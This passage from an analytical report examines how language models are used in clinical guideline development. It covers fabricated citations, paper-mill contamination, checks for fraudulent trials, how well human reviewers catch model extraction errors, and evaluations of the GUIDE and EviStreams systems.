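The timing is loosely consistent with language models being the cause. The rate began to climb steeply in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues point out that models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and that papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. But a paper submitted at the end of 2022 would have come out by the summer of 2023, so the delay explains a rise in mid-2024 only if most authors started using the tools about a year after they appeared.

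Many of the fabricated references also look model-generated. In a 2025 paper on techniques for diverting urine after surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Each one fit the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists and was dated 2023 or 2024. Earlier studies cited in the letter estimated that models had made up 30% to 69% of the references they produced on biomedical subjects.

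Other papers appear to come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In 2025 one surgical journal published 11 papers that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references between them, on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Mills can also use language models, so evidence of a mill doesn't rule out AI. Changes in which journals the archive indexes may also have contributed.

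Topaz says in the interview with Lin that the audit could not determine the cause. To do that, researchers would need to find out how the affected papers were written. Topaz also says that the team did not follow patients, so it can't quantify any harm from fabricated references.

### Invented citations in US federal health documents

In May 2025 the Trump administration published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on the causes of chronic disease. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the 522 studies it cited did not exist (Fortune, 2025). The original NOTUS investigation, *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025), reports that the White House press secretary spoke of "formatting issues" and declined to say whether anyone had used AI. According to iAfrica, *The Washington Post* found a marker associated with OpenAI in several of the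 report's web links. This is strong evidence that someone had used AI.

Within days a new version replaced all seven citations, five of them with completely different references. It also changed the wording of the findings in places, as Tuquero (2025) describes in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*. A guideline team should be wary of this kind of repair, because someone looking for a paper to support an existing sentence will often find one, whatever the rest of the evidence shows. If a reference turns out to be invented, the team should treat the claim as unsupported and search again.

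In the other case, which reached a court, the Department of Health and Human Services had rewritten the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy and cited public health studies in support. Of the seven cited articles that Judge Christopher Cooper examined, two appeared to be made up and three were not in the journals named, according to a news account quoted in Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). Cooper called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which is an inference from the pattern rather than a finding about how officials wrote the documents. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) likewise reports only that the studies may be AI-generated. The *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026), dated 19 August, blocks the policy in part until a final ruling.

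Neither document is a clinical guideline. Reporters and a judge found the errors by looking up the references, which anyone on the staff could have done before publication.

### A suspected paper mill in the reference lists of guidelines

Researchers in many countries listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network as an affiliation, but it did not exist as a scientific organisation. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes it as a scheme for selling authorship, which the same outlet had exposed in 2022. The papers were published in real journals, so looking up the references would not have revealed the problem.

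McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, followed nearly 2,000 publications connected with the network. Clinical guidelines had cited 12 of them, policy documents 57 and patents 480. Of the 278 authors McIntosh traced, more than 90% kept publishing after the exposure, and 23% had links to a grant.

For an earlier study, *How a Questionable Research Network Manipulated Scholarly Publishing*, McIntosh, Draux and colleagues looked for the network's papers by searching for its name in places such as affiliations, funding statements and acknowledgements. Digital Science (2025) counts just over 120 publications that listed the network between 2019 and 2022. Retraction Watch describes all of the nearly 2,000 publications as listing it, but this larger set may well include other work by the same people, some of which could be sound.

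A citation in a guideline doesn't establish that the paper influenced a recommendation, since the panel may have cited it as background or to reject it. But counting only direct citations misses papers that reach guidelines through systematic reviews, the usual route for trials. Guidelines cited twelve of the 2,000 papers (0.6%), and without the rate for ordinary neuroscience papers, it is hard to say whether panels were any more careful with these.

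Paper mill articles get into systematic reviews. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) found 124 citations of such articles after their retraction, 13 of them more than 500 days later. Oncology was the most affected field.

### Three levels of checking

A reference in a guideline can fail in several ways, and each check catches only some of them.

| Problem | Looking up the reference | Reading the cited article | Examining the study itself |
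|---|---|---|---|
| The article does not exist | Catches it | – | – |
| The article exists but does not support the claim | Misses it | Catches it | – |
| A model invented a value during extraction | Misses it | Catches it | – |
| A journal has retracted the article | Catches it if the database lists retractions | May miss it in a saved copy | Catches it |
| Someone published a trial with false data | Misses it | Misses it | Sometimes catches it |

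Looking up a reference takes little effort, and software can do most of it. The check has to compare the title, authors and year as well as the identifier, because an invented reference may carry the identifier of a real article. Reading a reference without looking it up is a poor substitute. Topaz started the audit after a chatbot put an invented reference in a commentary Topaz was writing. Topaz had checked the citations over several rounds of revision, but it was a journal editor who questioned the invented one.

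A systematic search gives some protection against nonexistent articles, because a database can't return a record it doesn't hold and nobody can extract data from an article they can't obtain. Invented references are more likely to turn up in the parts of a guideline that don't come from the search, such as the background or the paragraphs on cost, patients' values and equity in an evidence-to-decision framework. These are also parts that a panel might ask a language model to draft.

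Checking whether a real article supports a claim takes longer, because someone has to find the relevant passage. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a "bigger and more important problem" than invented ones. Such citations were a problem long before language models. Systematic reviews cited in the *Lancet* letter found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, though many of these may be as small as a wrong page number.

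A fraudulent trial passes both of these checks and may also be rated at low risk of bias, because anyone who makes up a trial can describe a central randomisation service, blinded assessors and no dropouts. Under Core GRADE, reviewers use only the low-risk trials when high-risk and low-risk trials disagree. A well-written fraud could then displace honest trials whose investigators had admitted the trials' flaws.

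### Examining the trial itself

Reviewers have not usually asked whether a trial's data are genuine, according to the *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*. Under the protocol, the tool's developers would ask experts for every check they knew of, try the checks on systematic reviews, have experts vote on them in several rounds, choose the final set at a meeting, and test a draft in new reviews. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) have now published the tool in *INSPECT-SR* to help reviewers assess the trustworthiness of randomised trials.

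A natural first check is the trial's registry entry, which should predate recruitment and match the article's sample size, dates and outcomes. A small clinic that claims to have recruited hundreds of patients with a rare disease in a few months needs to explain how.

Some false data are arithmetically impossible. Suppose a trial reports an average pain score of 3.47 for 20 patients, on a scale of whole numbers. The scores would have to add up to 69.4, which whole numbers can't do. The nearest possible averages are 3.45 and 3.50. But if one patient's score was missing, the other 19 could have a total of 66 and an average of 3.47. A failed check is therefore a reason to ask the investigators for the data, not proof of fraud. The check will also miss some fraud, because a careful fabricator can make the numbers add up.

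The authors' other work can also provide warning signs. Digital Science lists several for the Pharmakon network, including funders and affiliations that nobody could verify and many citations within a short time. *Beyond Retractions* (2026) describes the network's members as "citing one another and acknowledging a fake funder". Many of them were doctoral students or early-career researchers, and an unusual list of collaborators is weak evidence about any one trial. Such signs are better for deciding which data to examine first than for excluding trials because of who wrote them.

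Some frauds take less work to detect. In AusDoc's *Retracted studies ‘contaminate’ 157 clinical practice guidelines, BMJ study finds*, Ben Mol, another of the tool's authors, says of some junk studies that "even a blind cow can see it". For trials that a journal has already retracted, reviewers only need to check a list. The Retraction Watch Database, now part of Crossref, had more than 60,000 entries by September 2025 (Retraction Watch, 2025). Such a list depends on journals retracting papers, which often takes them years.

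### A checking sequence for a living guideline

The team behind a living guideline can build these checks into each update:

1. Import study records directly from the databases, with their identifiers, and don't let a model supply references from memory.
2. Run the identifiers of all included studies, old and new, against a list of retractions, corrections and expressions of concern.
3. Assess each new trial with INSPECT-SR before anyone has seen how it changes the pooled result.
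4. Repeat the meta-analysis without the trials in doubt, and report both results.
5. Look up every other reference in the draft, and search a second database by title before deciding that one is invented.
6. Have a person compare each claim that supports a recommendation with the passage it cites.
7. If a trial has to come out, redo the certainty rating and take the result to the panel, even if the latest search found nothing new.

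The order in step 3 matters because deciding whether a trial is suspect takes some judgement, and a team that already knows the trial weakens the case for its favoured treatment may look harder for faults. The protocol should also state in advance what the team will do with a trial that fails the assessment, for instance leave it out of the main analysis until the investigators reply.

In step 4, removing one trial at a time may not be enough. If one group published two fraudulent trials with similar results, each will make the other look credible, so the team should also remove all of that group's trials together. If the two flawed trials in the kidney stone review were fabricated, removing both would bring drug A's benefit below the panel's threshold.

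Teams most easily forget to recheck the studies they have already included. In the study of trial retractions described at the start, a check just before publication could have warned 324 of the 847 teams. The other 523 teams published before any of the retractions, so only a later check could have helped them. In a conventional review, nobody is assigned to do this later check, but a living review already has a team and a schedule.

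Corrections rarely happen without a schedule. *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?* cites an investigation in which Avenell and colleagues examined 68 reviews, guidelines and trials that had referenced a group of trial reports affected by misconduct. They judged that the findings of 13 guidelines or reviews would probably change if those reports were excluded. By 2018 only one of the 68 appeared to have been reassessed, which led to a correction.

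A guideline can also depend on reviews by other teams, which may include trials that a journal has since retracted. Checking the status of the review itself won't reveal this. The guideline team needs the review's list of included studies, and can run their identifiers through the same retraction check it uses for its own included studies.

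## How well human checking catches machine errors

Nearly every system described so far relies on a person to correct the model's errors. How many errors that person catches depends on what they see and when they see it. Reading an article and then comparing one's own notes with the model's output is a different task from checking a form the model has already filled in.

Suppose a model extracts 1,000 items for a review and gets 100 of them wrong. The team could check its work in four ways:

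1. **Verification.** A person compares each of the model's answers with the article and corrects it where necessary.
2. **Independent extraction.** A person extracts the same items without seeing the model's answers, and an adjudicator settles the differences.
3. **Two models.** A second model extracts the same items, and people look only at those on which the models differ.
4. **Audit.** People check a random sample of the items.

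| Arrangement | Assumption | Items people handle | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Verifier catches 70% of errors | 1,000 | 30 |
| Independent extraction | Person gets 10% of items wrong | 1,000, plus about 180 differences | At most about 10 |
| Two models | Second model repeats 40% of the first one's errors | About 120 differences | 40 |
| Audit | Sample of 10% | 100 | About 90 |

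If a model gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong, an independent reader with a 10% error rate will also get about 10 of those 100 wrong. Those errors stay hidden only if both gave the same wrong answer. The reader will disagree with the model on the other 90, but will also make mistakes on about 90 of the 900 items the model got right, so about half of the 180 disagreements come from the reader's errors. A 10% error rate is realistic for people, at least in screening. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) put it at 10.76% in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*.

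Suppose the second reader is another model that also makes 100 errors, 40 of which it shares with the first. Each model then has 60 errors of its own, so the adjudicator sees 120 differences. The team has fewer disagreements to settle and may take this as a good sign, although four times as many errors go undetected. These figures also assume that the adjudicator is always right.

### Trusting the answer on the screen

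The 70% catch rate is optimistic if the verifier tends to believe the model. Undue trust in a machine's answer is called automation bias, and most of the recent evidence on it comes from studies of doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

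Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if accuracy in the other half was unaffected, it fell by about 28 points where the advice was wrong. The effect may have been larger among participants who read the flawed advice, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

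*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

Doctors also have trouble recognising false research findings from the text alone. In *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, Yesil (2026) reports a survey of 20 emergency physicians and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals. Each read four abstracts written by GPT-5, half of them containing intentionally false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 true abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones. They rated both kinds similarly for accuracy, and were more willing to act on abstracts that seemed accurate, precise and well structured. With so few doctors, the difference between 31 and 23 could be due to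 chance.

None of these people had the task of a review team's verifier, who has the article open and can usually find the right number in it. Studies of human extractors come closer to that task, but their findings conflict. Mathes and colleagues describe a comparison on 30 trials in which one extractor and a verifier made significantly more errors than two independent extractors, who took 49 minutes longer. The pooled results hardly differed between the two methods. In the later randomised trial by Saldanha and colleagues, error rates were about the same, but independent extraction took 142 minutes per study and verification about 90.

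In those studies, the verifier checked a colleague's work. The six-review study of Claude did not test whether reviewers trust a model more or less than a colleague.

### EviStreams: two reviewers, one pre-filled form

EviStreams is an open-source extraction platform that a University of Pennsylvania team built for the American Dental Association's living guidelines. Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *EVISTREAMS*, describe a process with people at several points:

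1. A methodologist names and describes each field on the extraction form. The system groups the fields into a plan, and nothing runs until the methodologist approves it.
2. The system adds hints about where to look and rules about what to record, such as the number of patients analysed instead of the number enrolled. The methodologist tries the form on three to five papers and edits any definition that gives wrong answers.
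3. The model fills in the form for the remaining papers and shows each value beside the passage it came from.
4. Two reviewers separately accept or correct the values. A reviewer who changes one attaches a passage that supports the change.
5. An adjudicator settles the differences. The system keeps the model's value, both reviewers' entries and the final decision.

The reviewers can't see each other's entries, but both see the model's answer before they give their own. This makes the process double verification, which is weaker than independent extraction. If each reviewer caught 70% of the errors regardless of what the other caught, 9 of every 100 errors would remain (100 × 0.3 × 0.3). But an error that one reviewer misses is probably hard to spot, and the same pre-filled answer may mislead both. If the second reviewer caught only a third of the errors the first had missed, 20 would remain.

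When the model and both reviewers give the same answer for a field, it counts as agreed, and the adjudicator has no conflict to resolve. The audit record then contains three identical entries, though the reviewers may have accepted the model's answer rather than reached it independently.

A team can keep human readings independent by having people extract the data before they see the machine's output. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a 2026 review, two people extracted the data independently and only then consulted the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a system like EviStreams, hiding the pre-filled values from just one of the two reviewers would restore an independent reading.

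Source passages make verification quicker and should expose many invented values. They help less with omissions, because the model has no passage to show for a result it did not find. Among the errors that Kosuri and colleagues traced to the models, 75 were missing rows and 63 were values marked "not reported" although the article stated them plainly. Omissions also escaped notice in GUIDE, a project that used language models to update a clinical guideline.

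A quoted passage may also be genuine but not support the value beside it. In *ReviewPilot*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a system that labels a value "verified" when software finds the quoted text in the PDF. They point out that this shows only that the text is there, but a reviewer could easily take the label to mean more. ReviewPilot also flags an exclusion for human review if it can't locate the supporting quotation, but the record stays excluded unless someone overrides the decision.

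A team can also use the audit record to check the reviewers. If the model gets about 10% of items wrong and a reviewer changes only 1%, that reviewer is probably accepting answers without reading the articles. The team could also plant 20 wrong values, count how many each reviewer corrects, and then restore the right ones. It could then use the measured catch rate instead of the assumed 70%.

### Do field definitions matter more than the model?

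Kosuri and colleagues scored the uncorrected output of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 125 studies from published reviews of oral cancer tests, antibiotics for jaw surgery, gum disease treatment and ibuprofen for children. The models' F1 scores were between 0.74 and 0.90, and within about 0.05 of each other on every topic. The researchers did not measure how many errors human reviewers catch.

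The researchers then removed the hints, rules and examples, leaving only each field's description. The models scored higher with the full definitions in 40 of 51 comparisons, by an average of 0.049. The median gain was only 0.014, as one form raised the average a lot. On that form, which described the diagnostic test in the oral cancer studies, Claude's score fell from 0.724 to 0.247 without the extra guidance, and the other two models' scores fell about as far.

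Without that form, the average gain was 0.023. The gap between the best and worst model averaged about 0.03 across the four topics, so the conclusion that definitions matter more than the model depends largely on one form. The gain may also be inflated, because the team had refined the definitions on papers from the same reviews it used for scoring. A trial run on a few papers is still worthwhile, because it takes little work and a team can't know in advance which of its forms will fail like this.

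Unclear definitions also limit what human checking can achieve. Kosuri and colleagues classified 1,003 differences between the models' answers and the published data, in 52 studies chosen partly because they contained many errors.

| Source of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| Published value wrong, blank or wrongly marked "not reported" | 27% |
| Original reviewers followed a convention the article doesn't state, such as calculating a standard deviation | 24% |
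| Two defensible readings | 11% |
| Same answer in different words | 6% |
| Model error | 30% |
| Unclear | 2% |

Roughly 270 of the differences came from errors in the published data, even though two people had extracted those data independently and agreed on the result. Independent extraction by people therefore misses some errors, and a model can help find them. However, a language model first classified the differences, and a methodologist then verified its classifications. Automation bias could have affected that check, so the true share of model errors may be higher.

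### Readers who make the same mistakes

*Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on what a second reader can add when nobody sees the model's answer. Five language models applied three checklists that two people had already completed separately before reaching a consensus. PRISMA covers how completely a systematic review reports its methods and results, AMSTAR covers how rigorous those methods are, and PRECIS-2 rates how closely a trial resembles everyday care. The researchers paired one person's ratings with one model's, accepted the ratings that matched, and sent the rest to a second person.

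| | PRISMA | AMSTAR | PRECIS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one person | 89% | 89% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 70% | 74% | 55% |
| Model in the highlighted pair | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-3.5 |
| Accuracy where person and model agreed | 96% | 95% | 86% |
| Ratings deferred to a second person | 35% | 30% | 71% |
| Errors among ratings on which all nine model runs agreed | 12% | 11% | 21% |

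On the two simpler checklists, a model much less accurate than the person was still a useful second reader because it usually made different mistakes. The second person would have had to rate only about a third of the items. The arrangement saved little work on PRECIS-2. The two people agreed on only 57% of those ratings, which suggests that the task is hard to define. Woelfle and colleagues warn that the real saving may be smaller, since the person rating the deferred items may have to read much of the article anyway.

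Claude 2 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but their results show how much the choice of second reader matters. The first human rater's PRISMA ratings differed from the consensus on 338 of 3,024 items. Claude 2 gave the same wrong rating as the human on 87 of these, or 26%. GPT-4 did so on at least 239, or 71%, and pairing it with the human was no more accurate than the human alone. The 40% in the worked example is well within the range between these two rates.

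The last row of the table, which combines two runs each of four models and one run of GPT-4, is evidence that different models make the same errors. On PRISMA, 12% of the five models' unanimous ratings were wrong. If the models had erred independently, it would have been under 3%. Some of those "errors" may be mistakes in the human consensus, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

Data extraction gives a similar result. When GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted data from the same articles, they agreed on 87% of the answers, and 6% of the agreed answers were wrong, so about 40% of GPT-4 Turbo's errors were also Claude's. The models then criticised each other's answers and agreed on 25 of the 49 they had disputed. About six of these new agreements were wrong, and a person who reviewed only the remaining disagreements would miss them.

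Newer models can still fail together. In the knee-surgery test described earlier, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro fell short together more often than separately. The three 2026 models in the EviStreams test all failed on the same form when its definitions lacked detail, so running all three would not have protected the team that wrote it.

### What a random sample can reveal

Audits are better for finding patterns of error than for correcting individual errors. Suppose a model confuses the standard error with the standard deviation in 10 of 100 trials. A random sample of 10 trials has about a two in three chance of including at least one affected trial. Once the auditor recognises the mistake, the team can search the other 90 trials for it. If the mistake occurred in only one trial, a sample of the same size would miss it nine times out of ten.

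An audit's result should affect what the team does next. *An evaluation of the completeness of safety reporting* examined trials of complementary medicine. People extracted the data, and two authors checked a random 10% of the trials. They changed 6.5% of the data they checked, judged that none of the changes threatened the data's reliability, and did not verify the rest. That may be reasonable for a survey of reporting, but a guideline team that found the same error rate after checking 100 of 1,000 items should expect about 58 more errors in the other 900.

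### Choosing a check for each task

Screening large searches with two models in parallel makes the best use of human time. People should read every record that either model keeps and a random sample of those that both reject. The reading workload depends mainly on how many records the models keep. The sample should be larger when the models come from the same supplier or share a prompt, because they are more likely to make errors on the same records.

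Verification suits descriptive items such as country, dose and length of follow-up, where the answer is usually in a single passage and a mistake rarely changes the pooled result. Extracting the 12 kidney stone trials with verification would take about 17 hours at the six-review study's median of 84 minutes per study, compared with 28 hours for two independent extractors at 142 minutes per study.

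A person should extract the numbers that enter the meta-analysis before seeing the model's answer. This may take about as long as verification. If the 142 minutes include both extractors' time, replacing one extractor with a model leaves at least 71 minutes, perhaps 80 or 90 with adjudication. Each kidney stone trial needs 14 of these numbers, or 168 for the whole review: the events and participants in each group for stones and for side effects, and the average, standard deviation and number of patients in each group for quality of life. A verifier can check the model's answers for everything else.

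A person should rate risk of bias and certainty, and give reasons, before seeing the model's rating. The PRECIS-2 result suggests that a team should expect to discuss most of the harder items, so it should plan for nearly the full time of two people. A model may still be useful as a third reader, because a disagreement may point to a passage that both people overlooked.

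## GUIDE: updating a clinical guideline with language models and an expert panel

GUIDE is a system of language models that takes a clinical question through searching, screening, extraction and rating to a draft recommendation. Of the checks just described, it relies heavily on the one that takes the least human work, in which people look only where two models disagree. Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) built GUIDE at an eye hospital of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou and tested it on published guidelines and in one live update.

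Before GUIDE, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Recommendations With Large Language Models*, studied whether five language models could feasibly be used to formulate recommendations. Another earlier system, Quicker, covered the whole process from question to recommendation. Lin and colleagues argue that linking the steps is not enough, because a guideline also needs experts who agree on the recommendation and take responsibility for it.

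### Seven steps, and when an expert acts

| Step | What the software does | When an expert acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Drafts the population, intervention, comparison and outcomes, then a review protocol | Always |
| 2. Search | Two models write separate search strategies | If the numbers of records differ by more than 30%, or fewer than half of all the records found appear in both searches |
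| 3. Screening | Both models screen abstracts, then full texts | If they disagree about a full text |
| 4. Extraction | Both models extract the data | If their answers differ |
| 5. Certainty | Both models judge risk of bias and apply GRADE | If their ratings differ |
| 6. Evidence to decision | A simulated panel weighs benefits, harms, costs and values | Always |
| 7. Recommendation | The panel drafts a statement | Always |

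GUIDE uses two models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. A third program, the "AI reviewer", compares their output and alerts the expert. When screening abstracts, GUIDE keeps any record that either model selects, and nobody looks at the records that both reject. Experts also decide which trials are similar enough to pool, and ordinary statistical software does the calculation.

The paper describes step 5 inconsistently. In its table of working modes, experts routinely intervene on certainty ratings, but in its methods they intervene only when the models disagree. The time records fit the description in the methods. In the main test, the expert spent an average of five minutes on the 25 or so evidence profiles for each question, about 12 seconds per profile. The models rate only four of GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty, leaving out publication bias.

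The simulated panel imitates the Delphi method, in which experts give their views in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Users choose from eight roles, such as health economist or patient representative, and GPT-4.1 plays all of them. A chair, also GPT-4.1, gives every member the evidence, collects their opinions and runs further rounds until the members reach consensus. People can watch and give instructions between rounds. In the tests on published guidelines, they stayed out of this step because they might have remembered what the guidelines recommended.

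### Twelve questions about eye care

For the main test, Lin and colleagues took 12 questions from four eye-care guidelines by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. A specialist with over ten years' experience worked with GUIDE on each question. The researchers tested the steps separately and started each one from NICE's own material, so that a mistake in one step would not affect the next. They then repeated the test with GPT-4.1 alone, without the experts, the second model or the AI reviewer.

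| Measure, compared with NICE | Full system | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies found by the search | 98.81% | 92.58% |
| Relevant studies left after screening | 88.85% | 79.80% |
| Precision after screening | 84.60% | 66.09% |
| Extraction accuracy | 98.02% | 85.30% |
| Agreement on risk of bias | 82.80% | 69.54% |
| Agreement on certainty | 86.06% | 68.78% |
| Recommendations matching exactly | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

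One more recommendation from the full system partially matched NICE's. Lin and colleagues count partial matches as agreement, which gives 11 of 12, or 91.67%. Each question took 162 minutes on average, including about 47 minutes (28.7%) of human work.

The full system still lost about one relevant study in nine, and the experts had little chance to prevent it. During full-text screening, sensitivity fell from 93.57% to 88.85%. The models disagreed about 22 articles at that stage, and the experts made the same decision as NICE on 21 of them, so they can have lost at most one relevant study. Both models must have rejected the others, and the system did not alert the experts when the models agreed. The experts ruled on only 1.6% of the 1,369 articles that had passed abstract screening. The paper gives this share as 16.3%, but that is 22 as a percentage of the 135 articles finally included.

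Agreement on certainty was higher than agreement on risk of bias, one of the components of certainty. If both figures cover the same evidence profiles, GUIDE and NICE sometimes gave the same certainty rating for different reasons. This can happen when one rater lowers the rating by a level for risk of bias and the other lowers it by a level for imprecision.

### Numbers that neither model found

The experts checked 23% of the extracted items, nearly nine tenths of them numbers, because the two models had given different answers. After these corrections, 1.98% of items were still wrong, all of them missing numbers. The AI reviewer flagged only mismatches, so it did not alert the experts when both models missed the same result.

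GPT-4.1 alone omitted 14.7% of items. If DeepSeek-R1 omitted as many and the two models' omissions were independent, both would miss about 2.2% of items (0.147 × 0.147), which is close to the observed rate. DeepSeek-R1 was therefore a good check on GPT-4.1 for these eye-care questions.

The check was much weaker in the next test, on 20 questions from cardiology, endocrinology, gastroenterology and respiratory medicine. Extraction accuracy fell to 81.13%, and all the errors were again omissions. If the two models had missed items independently, each would have had to miss about 43% of them for both to miss the same 18.87%. More likely, they tended to miss the same results, perhaps because the articles reported them awkwardly. The specialists working with GUIDE had no way of knowing that almost a fifth of the data was missing.

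A better rule would raise an alert for a blank. The extraction form would need a row for each protocol outcome in every study, and an expert would check the study whenever both models left a row empty. This would take time, and many blanks would be correct because trials do not report every outcome, but the expert would at least know which result to look for.

### What the experts contributed

Lin and colleagues compared GUIDE with GPT-4.1 alone and concluded that collaboration between people and models is critical at the stages that need the most judgement. The comparison can't establish this, because the GPT-4.1 setup lacked the experts, the second model and the cross-checking, and any of the three could explain a given difference.

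Much of the gain in sensitivity may come from the second model. The two versions differed by nine percentage points at the end, and six of those points were already present after the search, where the full system combines two sets of results. The experts' influence is easier to see in the number of records. GPT-4.1's own search returned 29,121 records, while the two combined searches returned 25,744. Combining searches can only add records, so the experts, who stepped in on four of the 12 questions, presumably narrowed the searches.

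The extraction result can also be interpreted in more than one way. If one model leaves a blank and the other finds a number, a program could take the number. This rule might have recovered most of the missing data without human involvement, provided the numbers were right.

Risk-of-bias assessment gives the best evidence that human judgement is needed, because the paper describes what went wrong without it. GPT-4.1 tended to accept that a trial had concealed its allocation when the trial report used the word "sealed", as in sealed envelopes. The experts noticed that the other details were missing and treated the omission as a possible source of bias.

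The fall from ten exact recommendations to six is the weakest evidence about the experts' contribution, because they took no part in the panel's deliberation even in the full version. The main difference at that step was that the full version used a simulated panel and the reduced version used a single model. With only 12 questions, a net difference of four could also be due to chance (p is at least 0.125 on the usual paired test).

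To separate these effects, researchers would have to test four versions, using one model or two, each with and without experts. They would have to use their own system, because Lin and colleagues are withholding GUIDE's source code for fear that people would use it without supervision.

### Other specialties and newer guidelines

Apart from extraction, results in the four other specialties were close to those for eye care. Sensitivity after screening was 88.83%, agreement on certainty was 82.23%, and 18 of the 20 recommendations agreed with NICE's at least partially. The researchers were still testing the steps separately, so the simulated panel worked from NICE's evidence rather than GUIDE's incomplete tables. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the missing numbers would have changed the panel's recommendations.

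These guidelines may also have been in the models' training data, so Lin and colleagues chose six questions on falls, fertility treatment and sepsis from guidelines that NICE published after both models were released. This time each step used the output of the one before, so errors could accumulate. Sensitivity was 87.75%, precision was 82.17%, and all six recommendations had the same direction as NICE's.

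That is encouraging, but six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 61%. Pointing in the same direction is also an easier standard than an exact match, since the recommendation can still cover the wrong patients or leave out a condition. The guidelines were new, but many of the trials behind them were probably older, so the models may have known the main results. The researchers had also refined the prompts on other questions from four of the guidelines they later used for testing, including the one on fertility.

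### A live update on lenses for cataract surgery

In cataract surgery, the surgeon replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one. A standard monofocal lens focuses at one distance, usually far away, so most patients need glasses for reading. Multifocal lenses focus at several distances but can cause halos and glare around lights. Lenses with extended depth of focus stretch the range of clear vision, mostly to arm's length. Another approach, monovision, sets one eye for distance and the other for near.

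In 2017 NICE advised surgeons not to offer multifocal lenses. Lin and colleagues chose this question for their live test because, they wrote, NICE had removed the recommendation for further consideration and prioritised the topic for an update. They seem to have misunderstood. NICE's *Recommendations* page for cataracts still includes the advice against multifocal lenses, and the items removed concern lens design and material. According to NICE's *May 2025 surveillance of cataracts in adults* (2025), the planned update is about lens design and material, which affect how often the membrane behind the new lens clouds over. The live test was therefore a realistic exercise, run separately from NICE's own work.

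Two cataract specialists, each with over 20 years' experience, used GUIDE to update the guideline. In a separate group that did the same update without GUIDE, two other specialists and an analyst prepared the evidence, and a committee of eight wrote the recommendation.

| | With GUIDE | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Records to screen | 1,107 | 1,012 |
| Reports included | 27 | 25 |
| Screening | 55 minutes | 54 hours |
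| Data extraction | 38 minutes | 76 hours |
| Whole update | 192 minutes, 65 of them expert time | 23 days |

The specialists made two important corrections early on. They added costs, which GUIDE had left out, to the list of outcomes, and they restricted the search to randomised trials and systematic reviews after GUIDE's first search returned 9,740 records.

The human group took about three hours to extract data from each report. Even if that was slow, the time saved is very large. Both groups replaced the "do not offer" recommendation with advice that surgeons consider multifocal lenses for suitable patients who want to depend less on glasses.

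### Two studies on which the models agreed

The supplement lists every report that each group included. GUIDE found all 25 of the human group's reports and two others, which the human group had read and rejected.

One was a 2022 Spanish study with 152 patients and seven lenses. The investigators assigned six of the lenses at random, but not the seventh, the monofocal lens. GUIDE's summary of the study mentions this, but GUIDE still pooled the study with randomised trials in comparisons with monofocal lenses. It also counted all 152 patients in comparisons that involved only some of the groups. For extended-depth lenses, GUIDE pooled this study with nine other trials and got a risk ratio for halos of 2.08 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.72). The human group pooled only the nine other trials and got 1.51 (1.03 to 2.20).

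The second was a 2025 trial with one manufacturer's lens in its title and another's in its methods section. The human group excluded it because they could not tell which lens the patients had received. The discrepancy is also a reason to question the trial's reliability.

GUIDE sent its specialists six full texts on which the models disagreed. The specialists rejected all six, one of them because the investigators had not assigned patients at random, so they evidently knew how to spot an ineligible study. But the models agreed on the Spanish study and the mislabelled trial, so GUIDE did not flag either to the specialists as a problem.

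The same thing happened with the certainty ratings. The models agreed on every rating of imprecision, which the paper attributes to objective criteria, but some of these ratings do not fit the intervals beside them. For the need for glasses after multifocal lenses compared with monovision, GUIDE's risk ratio was 0.40, with an interval from 0.06 to 2.59. That interval includes both a 94% reduction in risk and more than a doubling, but GUIDE rated the imprecision as not serious and the certainty of the evidence as moderate. In another comparison, an interval from 0.43 to 19.82 was rated the same way.

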